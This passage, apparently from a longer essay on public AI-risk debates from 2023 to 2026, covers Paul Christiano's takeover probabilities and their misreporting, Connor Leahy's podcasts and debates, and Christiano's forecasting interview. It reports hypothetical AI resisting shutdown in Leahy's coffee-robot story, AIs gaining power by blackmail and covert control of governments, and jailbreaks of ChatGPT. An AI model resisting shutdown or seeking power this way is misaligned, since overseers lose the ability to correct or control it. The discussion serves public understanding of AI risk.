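He was less careful in describing Tegmark's position, telling readers that Tegmark wanted a six-month pause on all AI development, which was far more than the pause letter had asked for. He himself asked readers to educate others and spread the word. He called the alignment problem a "moloch-trap", the same image Tegmark used, and argued that Bankless had spent years preparing its audience for this kind of coordination problem. He wrote that humanity had to survive before anyone could enjoy the future of crypto.

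Bankless also sold a set of 24 digital collectibles with the episode. Each is a token on the Ethereum blockchain that records who owns a piece of digital art. In the description on the marketplace OpenSea (2023), Bankless wrote, "We're on a mission to calm our fears on AI." But it had generated the artwork from Christiano's remark about "the most likely way we die", a scenario in which people have already deployed AI everywhere and could not survive if all those systems tried to kill them.

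The interview could calm or alarm listeners, depending on what they already believed. Those who had accepted Yudkowsky's account in February heard a respected researcher put the chance of something similar at 10–20%, while those who had never thought about AI risk heard that a former OpenAI team leader considered it quite possible that AI would kill most people.

### The breakdown of 27 April

Three days after the general release, Christiano published a short post, *My views on "doom"*. He told a reader he wrote it largely because he had seen people misinterpret a few numbers he quoted on a podcast.

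Liron Shapira, who campaigns on AI risk, tweeted on 25 April that Christiano gave a 50% chance of doom once AI systems are as intelligent as humans, and asked whether people should keep training smarter systems. The tweet later appeared in The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*. Shapira kept the condition about human-level AI, which many later writers dropped, but he did not explain what counted as doom.

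In the post, Christiano distinguished between the outcomes that the word had covered. He put the total probability of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave 15% to a takeover by systems that humans build, before human intellectual work was basically obsolete. He gave the other 7% to a later takeover, in which the AI that humans build does not seize control but builds smarter AI, and a takeover eventually follows.

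He gave a separate probability of 20% that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI, which he defined as AI that makes human labour obsolete. He attributed 11% to takeover and 9% to other causes, such as a war or terrorism made more destructive by new technology. He confirmed to a reader that "most" meant more than half.

His broadest figure was 46%, for humanity having somehow irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years. It has three parts:

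22% (takeover) + 9% (most people dying from other causes) + 15% (other permanent damage) = 46%

The last 15% covers mistakes people might make during a period of very rapid change. Christiano's examples were people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia and making unwise commitments. The sum leaves out the 11% for deaths in a takeover because the 22% already includes it. Adding 22%, 20% and 15% would give 57% and count that 11% twice.

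A journalist with this breakdown could write any of the following headlines without changing a single one of Christiano's beliefs.

| What the headline counts | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and most people die | 11 | 11% |
| AI systems built by humans take over | 15 | 15% |
| Most people die, from any of these causes | 11 + 9 | 20% |
| AI takes over, whether or not most people die | 15 + 7 | 22% |
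| AI takes over or most people die | 22 + 9 | 31% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future | 22 + 9 + 15 | 46% |

None of these figures is a probability of human extinction, which requires everyone to die. In the last sum, Christiano treated the 9% probability that most people die without a takeover as a probability of extinction. He later admitted that this was imprecise, though he thought the two probabilities were probably close.

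Christiano's estimates of a 22% chance of AI takeover and an 11% chance that most people die from one imply that most people survive in about half of takeovers. The two figures can be compared because he told a reader that almost all the takeover risk fell within the same ten years. He thought people would survive mainly because the AI systems cared about them a little. Unlike Yudkowsky, he thought it quite possible that AI would care enough to leave humans alive but too little to leave them in charge.

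Survival is even more common across the whole 46%. Outcomes in which most people die account for 20 percentage points, and in the other 26 most people live on in a world that has gone permanently wrong. His 46% is therefore not closely comparable to another person's 50% chance of extinction.

The remaining 54% also includes terrible futures from which humanity could recover. One reader imagined an immortal dictator who rules for a thousand years before humanity gets another chance. That future would not count towards Christiano's 46% because it would not be irreversible.

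The breakdown fits what he had said on Bankless. The post's 11% falls within the 10–20% he gave for a takeover with many or most people dead, and its 46% is close to his 50%. The wording changed slightly, from "human level" AI to AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and from "shortly after" to within ten years. A listener who had taken "shortly" to mean a few months would have badly misunderstood him.

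### Half a significant figure

Christiano asked readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures", less than the one significant figure needed to distinguish 20% from 30%. He also warned that his numbers changed from day to day, usually because they were imprecise rather than because he had learned anything new. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after.

Despite that warning, he used percentages as precise as 7% and 9% because he needed the parts to add up. The 46% total is as rough as its three parts. If all three were a third lower or higher, the total would be about 31% or 61%, which is close to the range of answers he said he might give on different days.

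Some of the comparisons would hold however much he revised his estimates. A takeover that kills most people cannot be more likely than a takeover, because it is one kind of takeover. The gap between his 20% for most people dying and his 22% for takeover is too small to show which is likelier. The gap between 11% and 46% is meaningful because most of it comes from outcomes included only in the larger figure.

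He told readers that only the 15% for takeover by systems that humans build was really related to his job. He did not recommend deferring even to that estimate, and definitely not to the others, which he had thought about only a bit in passing. The 15% makes up a third of the 46%, so most of the 50% chance of doom that people later quoted as an expert's estimate lay outside his field.

He explained to another reader that his estimates accounted for the effort he expected people to make to prevent disaster. His estimates for a world without that effort were higher.

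### The headlines of May 2023

Business Insider and Fortune both published their stories on 3 May, about a week after the interview. Christiano had given a breakdown of his probabilities six days earlier, but neither story mentioned it.

Business Insider put the 50% in its headline. The article quoted the 10–20% first, then the passage about a year's transition, and finally the 50/50, so a careful reader could work out why the second number was larger. Business Insider had contacted Christiano outside normal working hours and did not wait for a reply.

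Bove (2023), in Fortune's *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*, put the lower range and the outcome it referred to in the headline. But he quoted the 50-50 first and the 10–20% immediately after it, leaving out the explanation about speed that had come between them. In that order the two sentences seem to contradict each other, and "Overall", the first word of the 50-50 quotation, has nothing to sum up. He also wrote of a possible calamity "in the near future", although Christiano's 50-50 applied to the time after human-level AI, whenever that came.

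Other sites picked different numbers. Al-Sibai, in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, used 20%, the top of the lower range. She wrote that all bets were off once AI passed "the human sentience threshold", but in the remark she then quoted, Christiano was talking about what AI could do, not whether it had feelings. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* drew on Business Insider's article and gave a 50% chance in the headline, attributing the figure to "one of ChatGPT's creators". The writer later conceded that Christiano saw only a relatively small chance of AI wiping out most of humanity.

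Readers could therefore see 10–20%, 20% or 50% in headlines about one interview, all from things Christiano had said. Bove's headline was the most informative because it also named the event its figure referred to. A reader who saw only that AI might end in "doom" would probably have thought of extinction, for which Christiano had given no figure.

Christiano and the hosts also spent five minutes on whether to pause AI. None of these four articles quoted his answer, though three mentioned the pause letter. Business Insider wrote that he had joined "a growing number of voices" unnerved by AI, and went straight on to the experts who had signed the letter. Readers could easily have assumed he supported the letter.

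His probabilities do not settle that question. A 10–20% chance that most people die could justify a pause despite almost any drawback. But if the dangerous period lasts about a year, a six-month pause could be much more useful during that year than in the spring of 2023. A person with Christiano's estimates might reasonably prefer to agree on conditions for a later pause. That autumn, he became a leading advocate of responsible scaling policies.

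### The 50% figure in Washington

The 50% figure came up again in 2024, when the US government recruited Christiano to its new AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Before the appointment was official, The Daily Beast described him as a leading AI doomer who predicted a "50/50" chance of AI wiping out humanity. That was wrong, because in his breakdown most people survive in more than half of the futures that make up the 46%. The article also included the tweet in which Shapira mentioned the condition about human-level AI and did not say that everyone would die.

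The U.S. Department of Commerce confirmed Christiano's appointment as Head of AI Safety in April, in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that when a podcast asked him for the chance that AI would end in doom, he replied 50/50. His first reply to that question was 10–20%, but SiliconANGLE paired the question with his later, broader answer.

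Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* quotes an Ars Technica report that credited Christiano with pioneering RLHF but also repeated his 50% estimate. The report described fears that appointing a so-called doomer might encourage unscientific thinking at an agency devoted to measurement. His estimate was now being used to judge his fitness for the job, although he had told people not to defer to it.

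By 2026 Christiano was running the Alignment Research Center again and sat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

### The case for and against giving a number

Critics of doom probabilities say that a percentage makes a guess look like a measurement. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's 20% chance of rain by seeing whether it rained on about a fifth of the days that got that forecast, but a doom probability can't be checked this way because the event happens at most once. Christiano accepted much of this. He wrote that his numbers were best guesses, meant to quantify and communicate his beliefs, and that he had no calibrated model behind them.

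Agreement between forecasters may not mean much either. One person who replied to his post with similar estimates suspected that the similarity mostly showed how uninformative such numbers are. If people who think about AI risk tend to choose figures between 10% and 50% because these sound serious but not certain, several of them could agree without independent evidence.

The best reply to the charge of false precision is that words are even less clear than numbers. Describing the same interview, Bove wrote of a "non-zero chance" that AI could take control and even annihilate humanity, and in the next paragraph of a "very decent chance" of a potentially world-ending calamity. Hoffman thought the odds low(ish), and TechRadar's writer thought the chance of mass death relatively small. A reader given only these phrases could not tell whether Christiano's estimate was one in a million or one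 in three, and governments and researchers would respond very differently to those two risks.

Giving numbers also helps people find out how far they disagree, which they couldn't do if they simply called the risk serious. One reader, who put the chance of an irreversibly damaged future at 80–90%, had believed Christiano's estimate was closer to 20% than to 50%. When the reader saw that it was 46%, they realised the gap was much smaller than they had thought.

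Other people can also use a breakdown to test their own estimates. A later reader compared Christiano's figures with those of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, who had given about a 12% chance of doom and at least a 9% chance of human extinction by 2050. Extinction by 2050 therefore makes up at least three-quarters of Buterin's total. In Christiano's breakdown, most people dying within ten years of powerful AI, which is a less severe outcome than extinction, makes up 20 of the 46 percentage points, or 43%. The periods differ, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that someone with a much lower total can be far more pessimistic about whether people survive a disaster.

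The complaint about misquotation is harder to answer. Christiano defined every outcome, warned readers about precision and told them which estimates to distrust, yet journalists were still repeating an undefined 50% a year later. But most of the confusion came from the word "doom", not the percentage. Christiano described the outcome in the same sentence as the 10–20%, and Bove could fit both into a headline. He gave the 50/50 as a chance of "doom", which could mean anything from a permanent dictatorship to the death of everyone, and The Daily Beast reported it as the death of everyone.

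## Summer 2023: Connor Leahy argues for urgent regulation

In June 2023 Connor Leahy, the chief executive of Conjecture, argued on several podcasts that AI could soon kill everyone and that governments should stop the companies racing to build it. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023) came out on 22 June, and its host, Spencer Greenberg, put the common objections to Leahy. Bankless' *AI is a Ticking Time Bomb with Connor Leahy* (2023), an interview with David Hoffman, went to subscribers the next day and to everyone else on 26 June.

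Leahy also debated the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach in June and the hacker and entrepreneur George Hotz in August. Both agreed with him that very powerful AI was coming, but doubted that anyone could stop it. Hotz thought that trying would make things worse.

### Why he thought the danger was near

Leahy told Greenberg that humans control the planet because they are intelligent: "Humans go to the moon, chimps don't." The human brain is small and has well-known flaws, so he saw no reason for machines to stop at its level. A very intelligent machine would do better at almost any goal if it had more energy, more knowledge and nobody in its way. He thought it would disempower humans by default, even without hating them.

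Yudkowsky had said much the same on Bankless in February, but Leahy relied more on developments since then. He said GPT-4 was made with "some of the dumbest methods", yet it could reason and write complex stories. He argued that models became more powerful when developers gave them more data and computing power, and he thought ordinary engineering would overcome every obstacle he saw. He predicted at least as much progress in the next two years as in the last two, and even more in the two years after that. He said anyone who expected progress to stop should explain why.

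That is a fair demand of someone who thinks AI is about to stop improving. But a person can expect rapid improvement and still doubt that it will lead to an AI takeover, so Leahy had to argue separately that it would.

Greenberg pointed out that people are always announcing the end of the world. Leahy replied that anyone who dismisses a danger because earlier alarms were false is certain to be wrong the one time it matters. Greenberg added that this person would be right many times before then, like a chicken that expects every day not to be slaughtered and is wrong only on the last. The chicken judges its safety by the days it has survived and ignores what the farmer intends. Leahy wanted people to look at the technology itself, which is reasonable, but his case then depends on whether he understands the technology correctly.

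In its show notes, Bankless listed Leahy's claim that AI's power grows along two exponential curves, but did not name them. They are usually the computing power used for training and the efficiency of algorithms, and Leahy appealed to progress in both that summer. Their effects multiply, so if computing power doubled in a year and better algorithms halved the amount needed for a given result, models would improve as though computing power had quadrupled.

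Leahy worried most about AutoGPT, a free program that turned GPT-4 from a chatbot into an agent. The user types in a goal, and GPT-4 lists some steps and picks an action, such as searching the web, running code or saving a note. AutoGPT carries out the action and sends the result back to GPT-4, which picks the next action. When Leahy asked for an impressive piece of science, AutoGPT looked up promising fields, chose cancer research, made a note about a class of compounds and searched for papers. Each step needed his approval, but users could turn that requirement off. The example goal supplied with the program was to make as much money as possible.

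Leahy said he expected the world to end through systems like AutoGPT. He did not think AutoGPT itself was coherent enough to be dangerous, but he thought fixing the remaining weaknesses was a matter of time.

### From making money to killing everyone

Greenberg asked for one concrete scenario. Leahy disliked giving scenarios because critics find a weak detail and dismiss the whole argument, a game he called "futurist whack-a-mole". Instead, he asked what would happen if somebody had a thousand copies of an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, with no fear, mercy or need for sleep, and told them to maximise money. They might trade shares, he said, but they might also steal bitcoin, blackmail competitors or hire killers.

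When Greenberg said there was still a big gap between that and the end of the world, Leahy described two ways one could lead to the other. The AIs might improve their own software, do their own science and overwhelm humanity very quickly. Or they might gain power through the economy by replacing human workers, winning people's trust with invented faces and voices, and eventually controlling governments behind the scenes.

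Greenberg suggested breaking the gap into smaller questions, such as whether a thousand von Neumanns could make a billion dollars, whether they could use it to make another 100,000 of themselves, and whether those could build an army of drones. Each step sounded plausible to him. A series of plausible steps can still be unlikely as a whole, since four steps with an 80% chance each have a 41% chance of all succeeding. Leahy answered that the AIs would not depend on any one plan. He said he knew the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would win a game even though he could not predict Carlsen's moves.

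The chess comparison explains why Leahy's argument can hold even if a detail is missing. But chess players start with equal forces, and Carlsen's record is public. Humans would start with control of the power stations, the weapons and the computers on which the AI runs. Leahy and his critics disagree about how much intelligence it would take to overcome that advantage.

Bankless also promised listeners two categories of ways AI could end humanity, again without naming them in the notes. In the Hotz debate, Leahy distinguished misuse, where people use a controllable AI to do harm, from misalignment, where nobody controls the AI. He thought a superintelligence in the hands of a sadist could be worse than extinction, but he did not expect anyone to be able to control one, because nobody had solved the problem of making it obey its owner.

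Greenberg's strongest objection was that people do not pursue goals without limit. Someone who wants to be rich, for example, will not usually end all life on earth for the money. Leahy answered that most people are lazy, and pointed to exceptions such as speedrunners, who put enormous effort into finishing a video game a little faster. Greenberg said that even an Olympic athlete would not destroy the world for a medal, and Leahy asked whether the athlete would trample an ants' nest for one.

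Greenberg then offered another explanation, that people's many drives, such as resting, being happy and protecting their children, keep one another in check. Leahy largely agreed. He accepted that somebody might be able to build a lazy AI, or one that dislikes killing, but said nobody knew how.

That claim is more modest than his opening one and easier to defend. It criticises current methods instead of making a prediction about intelligence in general. Leahy said those methods produce relentless optimisers because developers train models to get the highest possible scores. But good scores do not prove that a model will pursue any goal without limit. A chess program, for example, plays to win but does not try to stop its owner from unplugging it.

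### "Can't we just turn it off?"

Leahy had two answers to this question, which he called old school and new school. In the old-school answer, a man tells a robot to fetch coffee as fast as possible, and it smashes through a wall and runs over his cats. When he reaches for the off button, the robot stops him because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off, even though it has no will to live. Leahy told the same story on a podcast from the Open Source Initiative, where the robot also throws the man's grandmother out of the way.

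He now answered that "people won't do that". Companies' share prices depended on putting AI into everything, he said, millions of people were using it, and hobbyists were running open models on their own machines. Greenberg added that even if 90% of companies fitted an off switch, the other 10% could still cause a disaster.

The coffee robot is a thought experiment about a machine that pursues one goal and understands what the button does. The newer answer relies only on ordinary commercial behaviour, which any listener could observe, so it is much more persuasive. It also describes a problem that a law could partly solve. A government could require a company to be able to shut down models on its own servers, but it could not recover copies of a model that its makers had given away, as Leahy's EleutherAI had done.

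Leahy added that somebody would first have to notice that something was wrong. He said people had "no idea" how neural networks work inside. When Greenberg suggested that this was an exaggeration, Leahy changed it to "basically no idea" and admitted that this was not much of an improvement. He explained that researchers could map some connections in a model, but they could not say why it had given a particular answer, or find and fix faulty reasoning.

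Greenberg also asked whether a really intelligent AI would know that its owner wanted his coffee without a murderous rampage. Leahy said it would, but the difficulty was getting it to care. He said ChatGPT could explain quite well what its makers intended, but a user with the right prompt could get it to ignore that. OpenAI's best people had tried hard to prevent this, he said, and Twitter users had defeated their efforts in two hours.

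### Ideology and government

The Bankless interview has about 14 minutes on what motivates the AI race and 18 on regulation. Bankless summarised Leahy's view as that the main developers all seem to be motivated by ideology rather than money. He told Greenberg that the heads of the leading laboratories believed AGI was possible and close. He had also advised a journalist to ask OpenAI's engineers, predicting they would say openly that AGI was coming soon and might kill everyone. People interested only in profit would have little reason to say that.

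Tegmark had described the same executives in April as decent people trapped by competition. Leahy dismissed this view. He recommended an essay whose title he remembered as "The problem isn't the incentives, it's you", and said that people who claimed to have no choice could simply stop. The difference matters for policy because public pressure would give executives who secretly want to slow down an excuse to do so, while believers will carry on until someone with authority stops them. Yet Leahy had just attributed the missing off switch to share prices, so his own explanation also included financial incentives.

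Leahy compared the developers to a drunk driver and said that people who think their work has a 10 or 20% chance of wiping out humanity, and do it anyway, should have their keys taken away. Listeners could accept this without sharing his fears if they took the developers at their word. He thought governments exist to solve this kind of problem, since a small group was endangering the public and its members could not agree to stop.

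Bankless reported that Leahy saw regulation as the "easiest and most effective way of buying us time". It meant restraining a handful of companies, which did not require any scientific discovery. Leahy had little hope of a quick technical solution. He told Greenberg that if the greatest physicists gave up string theory and worked on neural networks, they might understand them in ten years or so.

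Greenberg wondered whether smaller disasters would push people into acting first. Leahy said it was sociopathic to hope for deaths, and that governments had reacted far too late to Covid-19 after twenty years of warnings. He also thought there were only two times to react to an exponential, "too early or too late". If a danger doubles every year, it is only an eighth of its final size three years before the end, and anyone who raises the alarm then will look hysterical. This is a good argument for acting before everybody agrees, but it gives no way to work out how early is early enough. It would also support acting against any danger that someone claims is growing exponentially.

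Leahy asked listeners to talk about AI with friends and send their representatives angry letters because, he argued, politicians act on common knowledge. A hundred legislators may each be worried and still say nothing if each thinks the others are not, and persuading them one at a time in private does not help. Legislators need to know that the public is worried, and that the public knows they know.

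### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture's technical proposal was cognitive emulation, or CoEm. Leahy had discussed it in *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a podcast that Tegmark's Future of Life Institute released on 13 April, the same day as Fridman's interview with Tegmark. He first summarised it for Greenberg as building systems as smart as humans and no smarter. Greenberg replied that even an old chess computer is superhuman at one thing. Leahy accepted this and gave a better definition, a system that solves problems the way humans do.

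His example was a user who cannot write code and asks GPT-4 for a program. The user cannot tell whether the program does what they want or contains something malicious. GPT-4 will explain its work if asked, but the explanation may have nothing to do with how it produced the code, and asking again may produce a completely different explanation. A CoEm system would supply the program with a record of the reasoning that actually led to it, and the user could ask what evidence or logic supported any step.

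Leahy thought this was possible because human engineering already works this way. He did not understand his own computer, but thousands of people at Apple and its suppliers had each understood a part and explained it to others. Anyone with enough time could understand every step from transistor physics to the finished machine.

Greenberg objected that scientists often begin with a hunch they cannot explain and produce the orderly argument afterwards. Leahy largely agreed. He said that reproducing human intuition properly might take fifty years, so a CoEm system would use language models for the intuitive parts. He argued that most of science happens on paper and between people, outside any one person's head, and has to pass through ordinary language.

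The concession leaves a weakness in the plan. When a language model performs a step, the record shows what the model proposed but not why. This is still a great improvement if other steps can check the proposal, as an experiment checks a hunch. It gives less protection on tasks where nobody has a good check, and these tasks also troubled Christiano.

Leahy also acknowledged that CoEm was not a solution to alignment and that he did not know where to start on one. He said that if a user asked to be shot in the foot, an aligned system would refuse and bring flowers, whereas a CoEm system would take off the whole leg. It would be safe only for people who followed something like a 200-page manual. He said everyone would die if someone put it in a loop, as AutoGPT did with GPT-4, and told it to build nanotechnology. He therefore thought its owners would need state-level security, and he begged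 researchers to stop publishing.

A CoEm system was supposed to give its user the equivalent of a thousand human-level minds, rather than one mind a thousand times cleverer. But Leahy had told Greenberg earlier that a thousand ruthless von Neumanns could probably destroy the world. Unlike them, a CoEm system would have no aims of its own, so much would depend on who used it. The plan depends on governments almost as much as his call for regulation does. They would have to hold back faster and less transparent systems while someone built the CoEm, and then keep it from people who would misuse it.

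### The debate with Joscha Bach

Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), a technical podcast, released a better-quality recording of the Bach debate on 19 June as *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy* (2023). Bach thought AGI might arrive quite soon and called it one of the most exciting developments in the history of science. He considered global control of AI unrealistic and did not think anyone could write down a single set of human values for it to follow.

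Leahy argued from what he cared about, saying "I don't want my mom to die" and that he did not want Bach or the host to die either. He agreed that living alongside a friendly AGI would be wonderful, but said it would not happen by default. Leahy said that if Bach really believed people had no control over the future, he should spend time with his family until it was over. One listener complained in the comments that Leahy had been "annoying and standoffish" and had brushed aside the interesting questions.

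Bach imagined everyone having their own AGI that shared their values. Leahy said that somebody would have to work out how to build one, and that otherwise "you die, Joscha". Bach replied in a later interview, The Inside View's *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*. He said he expected to die within about thirty years anyway, and that AGI might even prevent his death. He agreed that a good AGI would not appear by magic, but thought too little work was going into AI that could share purposes with people.

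His reply is somewhat convincing against an argument about one's own mother, who will also die one day, but much less so against an argument about extinction, which would take decades of life from everyone now living and prevent any later generation from being born.

Bach also told The Inside View that Leahy could not settle a moral question by stating a preference, just as a thief cannot justify himself by saying he likes chocolate. This is a reasonable philosophical objection, but Leahy did not need much philosophy here, because almost everyone already wants their family to live. A policy can be based on that wish without a theory of why it is right.

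Bach's objection about control was more serious. Once AGI is possible, he said, every great power has a reason to build it, because a country that refuses may end up ruled by one that builds it. He thought nuclear weapons showed this, since the countries that had them stopped others from getting them but did not give up their own. Tegmark replied that this is a suicide race, but that argument would persuade only governments that already feared losing control of AGI.

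### The debate with George Hotz

Hotz had become famous for breaking the security of the iPhone and the PlayStation 3. Tim Scarfe of Machine Learning Street Talk introduced the 90-minute debate between Hotz and Leahy like a boxing match. He reminded the audience that Leahy had once called humanity "super super fucked", and Hotz opened by agreeing with Leahy.

Hotz feared that one company or government would have a superintelligence when he did not. He compared this to a farm where one man rules all the chickens because he is smarter than they are. In his view, restricting open models or access to computers would put everyone else in the chickens' position. He wanted AI spread as widely as possible, so that each person had an AI on their side and no single system could dominate. He doubted that thousands of competing AIs would ever agree to get rid of people.

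Leahy shared much of the fear of tyranny, but he replied that the competing AIs would not be on anyone's side. They might fight or trade with one another and ignore humans, who would fare like horses after people stopped using them for transport. He had told Bach that several superintelligences might even cooperate against humanity, since they would be better at cooperating than people are.

To show what he meant by control, Leahy asked whether Hotz could take LLaMA, an open language model, and produce one just as good that no user could trick into misbehaving. Hotz said he could not, but that this was a different problem from alignment, because a loyal friend can be fooled and still be loyal. Leahy conceded that the distinction was important and hard to draw. But Hotz also said that a weaker intelligence can never stand up to a stronger one. If so, even an AI aligned in his sense could protect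 him only until somebody built a stronger one, which is a problem for his plan.

Hotz said he could accept some limit on the computing power used for a training run, but that Leahy's limit, at around the level of GPT-3 or GPT-4, was far too low. He would start to worry when someone could use as much computation in a day as all of human civilisation had. Leahy called this a good argument and said he could be badly wrong about the number. He defended a low limit as ordinary caution when everyone's life might be at stake, and asked for a few years to understand the technology better. He also thought that far more efficient methods might be discovered, perhaps efficient enough to run human-level AI on a phone.

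Hotz objected that people who urge caution assume the world is safe without AI, even though thousands of nuclear weapons are ready to fire. Leahy said he did not assume this. They disagreed mainly about whether people could cooperate without a tyrant. Leahy thought cooperation was a technology that people had improved over centuries, so that two strangers can now share a room without fighting. Hotz thought fear of the state kept the peace. When Leahy suggested that people could cooperate well enough to stop anyone from building a hypothetical doomsday technology, Hotz said that this would require tyranny and that he would "rather die".

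Leahy's claims here were milder than his earlier statement to Greenberg that a powerful unaligned agent would kill everyone instantly. He put the chance that GPT-4 by itself was an existential danger at practically zero, and called a very fast takeoff unlikely, though he would not rule it out. He had also softened his claim when Greenberg asked whether the agent would have to be sufficiently powerful. Leahy agreed that it would, changed "instantly" to perhaps six months, and then said he did not know how fast takeoff would be, but that it would not last more than a few years. His first statement on a subject was often his most extreme, so listeners who heard only that would understand his views less well than those who also heard him questioned.

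### His predictions and the record

Leahy did not give Greenberg his own probability of doom; the 10 or 20% in his drunk-driver argument was the developers' figure. He said it was "game over" if things continued as they were, but also that the future was undecided and people could still solve the problem. He did not say how likely he thought a change of course was.

Leahy came closest to an argument about probability in a later debate with an advocate of faster AI development who posts as Beff Jezos. He said that people who keep rolling dice, with no plan to stop or to remove the bad faces, eventually roll death. In *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, a critic complained that he took about two hours and 40 minutes to make this point. His reasoning holds if the risk stays constant. With a 5% risk on every new generation of AI, the chance of disaster over twenty generations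 is 64%. But if each generation taught developers enough to halve the risk of the next, the total would stay below 10% however long they continued. So the argument depends on his claim that nobody was reducing the risk.

Leahy's forecast of continuing progress has held up well. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of model ability rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The top score rose 24 points in 29 months, from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, and then 17 points in the next 13 months, to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The index is only one measure, and Leahy never defined progress, but people who expected in 2023 that AI would stall were wrong.

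His other dated forecast was less accurate. He told Greenberg that within "the next couple of years" either everyone would die, or progress would slow or come under government control, or some laboratory would build a system safe enough to use under strict rules. More than three years later, people are alive, progress has not slowed, and the accord that American companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary. For the third possibility, Leahy meant systems with real guarantees about what they would do, which the black boxes he complained of in 2023 did not have. Developers might say that their current models qualify, but they would be using a looser standard than his.

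### From Conjecture to ControlAI

Leahy told Greenberg that Conjecture had started with research into the inner workings of neural networks and had done little policy work, but that he now spent much of his time talking to politicians, journalists and the public. By 2026 this had become his job, and according to the Modern CTO Podcast he stopped leading Conjecture that year. In a transcript published by CEOInterviews, a host introduces him as US executive director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on AI policy in Washington and London.

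His central argument has hardly changed. On The Great Simplification (2025), he told the host, Nate Hagens, that extinction still concerned him most, and that he expected a more intelligent species to win if it wanted humanity's resources. He was still discussing existential risk in May 2026, in the second part of *AI* (2026) on Hit Pause with Star Price.

In 2023 Leahy wanted governments to intervene partly so that someone could build safer systems such as CoEm. By 2026 his request was simpler. The Modern CTO Podcast summarised his position as the view that the safest path may be to ban superintelligence outright rather than pretend to understand it. A ban is easier to explain to a legislator than a record of machine reasoning, and it does not depend on Conjecture's research succeeding.

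He also talks more about harms short of extinction, such as job losses, which can worry even people who find extinction far-fetched. In a German interview from 2026, which CEOInterviews also published, he said that the valuations of companies like Anthropic are based on the assumption that they will automate all work. He recalled that when he worked at an AI company, customers only asked how many workers they could fire if they bought the product.

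According to CEOInterviews, Leahy has also warned of a "point of no return" within the next 18 months, which would put it around the start of 2028. This warning will be harder to check than his 2023 forecast, because people could pass such a point without noticing and still be alive years later.

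## October 2023: Paul Christiano answers Dwarkesh Patel's technical questions

Dwarkesh Patel released a three-hour interview with Paul Christiano on 31 October 2023, two months after Leahy's debate with Hotz. Patel had already interviewed Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, and he knew roughly how much computation went into a large model and what developers expected from the next one. He wanted to know how Christiano arrived at numbers like the percentages he had given on Bankless, which journalists had mostly just repeated, and he kept asking when the answers were inconsistent.

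### A date for the Dyson sphere

About 25 minutes into the Dwarkesh Podcast episode, Patel asked when there would be an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical shell or swarm of solar collectors around a star. One around the Sun would capture roughly a billion times as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Asking about a Dyson sphere avoids an argument about what counts as AGI, a term that Tegmark had used in two senses within one interview. But, as Christiano pointed out, building one takes a great deal of physical infrastructure as well as clever AI.

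He gave a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. He added that these figures were six or nine months old and that he had not revisited them.

Christiano allowed about two years between AI that does human jobs and a Dyson sphere, which he thought was slow compared with what Patel's other guests expected. For his 2030 forecast to hold, AI therefore had to be doing those jobs within three or four years of the interview. Patel called his timelines "relatively modest", which was true only in comparison with those of people like Amodei. In the survey that Grace and colleagues ran the same month, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, while Christiano gave a 40% chance to something far more extreme by 2040.

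Christiano was uncertain because he saw merit in two opposing arguments. AI was improving so fast that he could not name a task it would never do. But in 2023 it did hardly any valuable intellectual work on its own, so there was no record of it taking on one job after another from which to project the next. When Patel said it would be really weird if a much bigger model did not get smarter, Christiano agreed, but replied that "the question is how smart does it have to get?" Researchers could predict how much better a larger model would get at guessing the next word in a text, but not how good it had to be at that before it could run a research project.

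He also thought long tasks might be much harder to teach. A model learning to predict text gets feedback after every word, while one learning to do a month's work as an employee might get it only once, at the end. In the worst case, he said, the cost of training would rise in proportion to the length of the task. A working month has about 9,600 minutes, so on that assumption each month-long example would cost nearly 10,000 times as much as a one-minute example.

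Another of Christiano's arguments pointed to an earlier date. He had once compared products of evolution with their nearest human-made equivalents, such as leaves with solar panels, and found evolution ahead by a factor of about a thousand in many cases. If machine learning was behind the brain by a similar or somewhat larger factor, a training run of about 10²⁷ operations might be enough for human-like ability. Patel had guessed that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so such a run would need only 50 times as many.

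### Patel checks the arithmetic

Patel suggested counting in generations of models. GPT-5 and GPT-6 might both arrive within four years, each with ten times as many parameters as the last and ten times as much data. Each would then take 100 times as much computation as the last, so GPT-6 would take 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. Christiano preferred to talk about effective compute, which also counts better algorithms. He settled on a model with roughly 100,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4.

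He thought there was about a 50% chance that such a model would be clever enough to do most intellectual jobs. If it were, he gave only about a 50% chance that employers could use it without much further work, such as gathering special data, retraining the model for each role and reorganising the business around it. He and Patel called this work "schlep".

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

This gives a 25% chance that a model from about 2027 could more or less step into human jobs. Christiano then wanted to subtract something for delays. Governments or companies might choose to slow down, businesses might be bad at adopting the technology, or nobody might train such a large model in time. He did not say how much to subtract, but a 60% chance of avoiding all these delays would bring the 25% down to 15%, his figure for 2030.

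The figure for 2040 was harder to defend. Patel asked how a 50% chance of a clever enough model within four years could be consistent with only 40% by 2040, after the growth in between. More time should help with both of Christiano's conditions, since models would keep improving and people would have years to get through the schlep.

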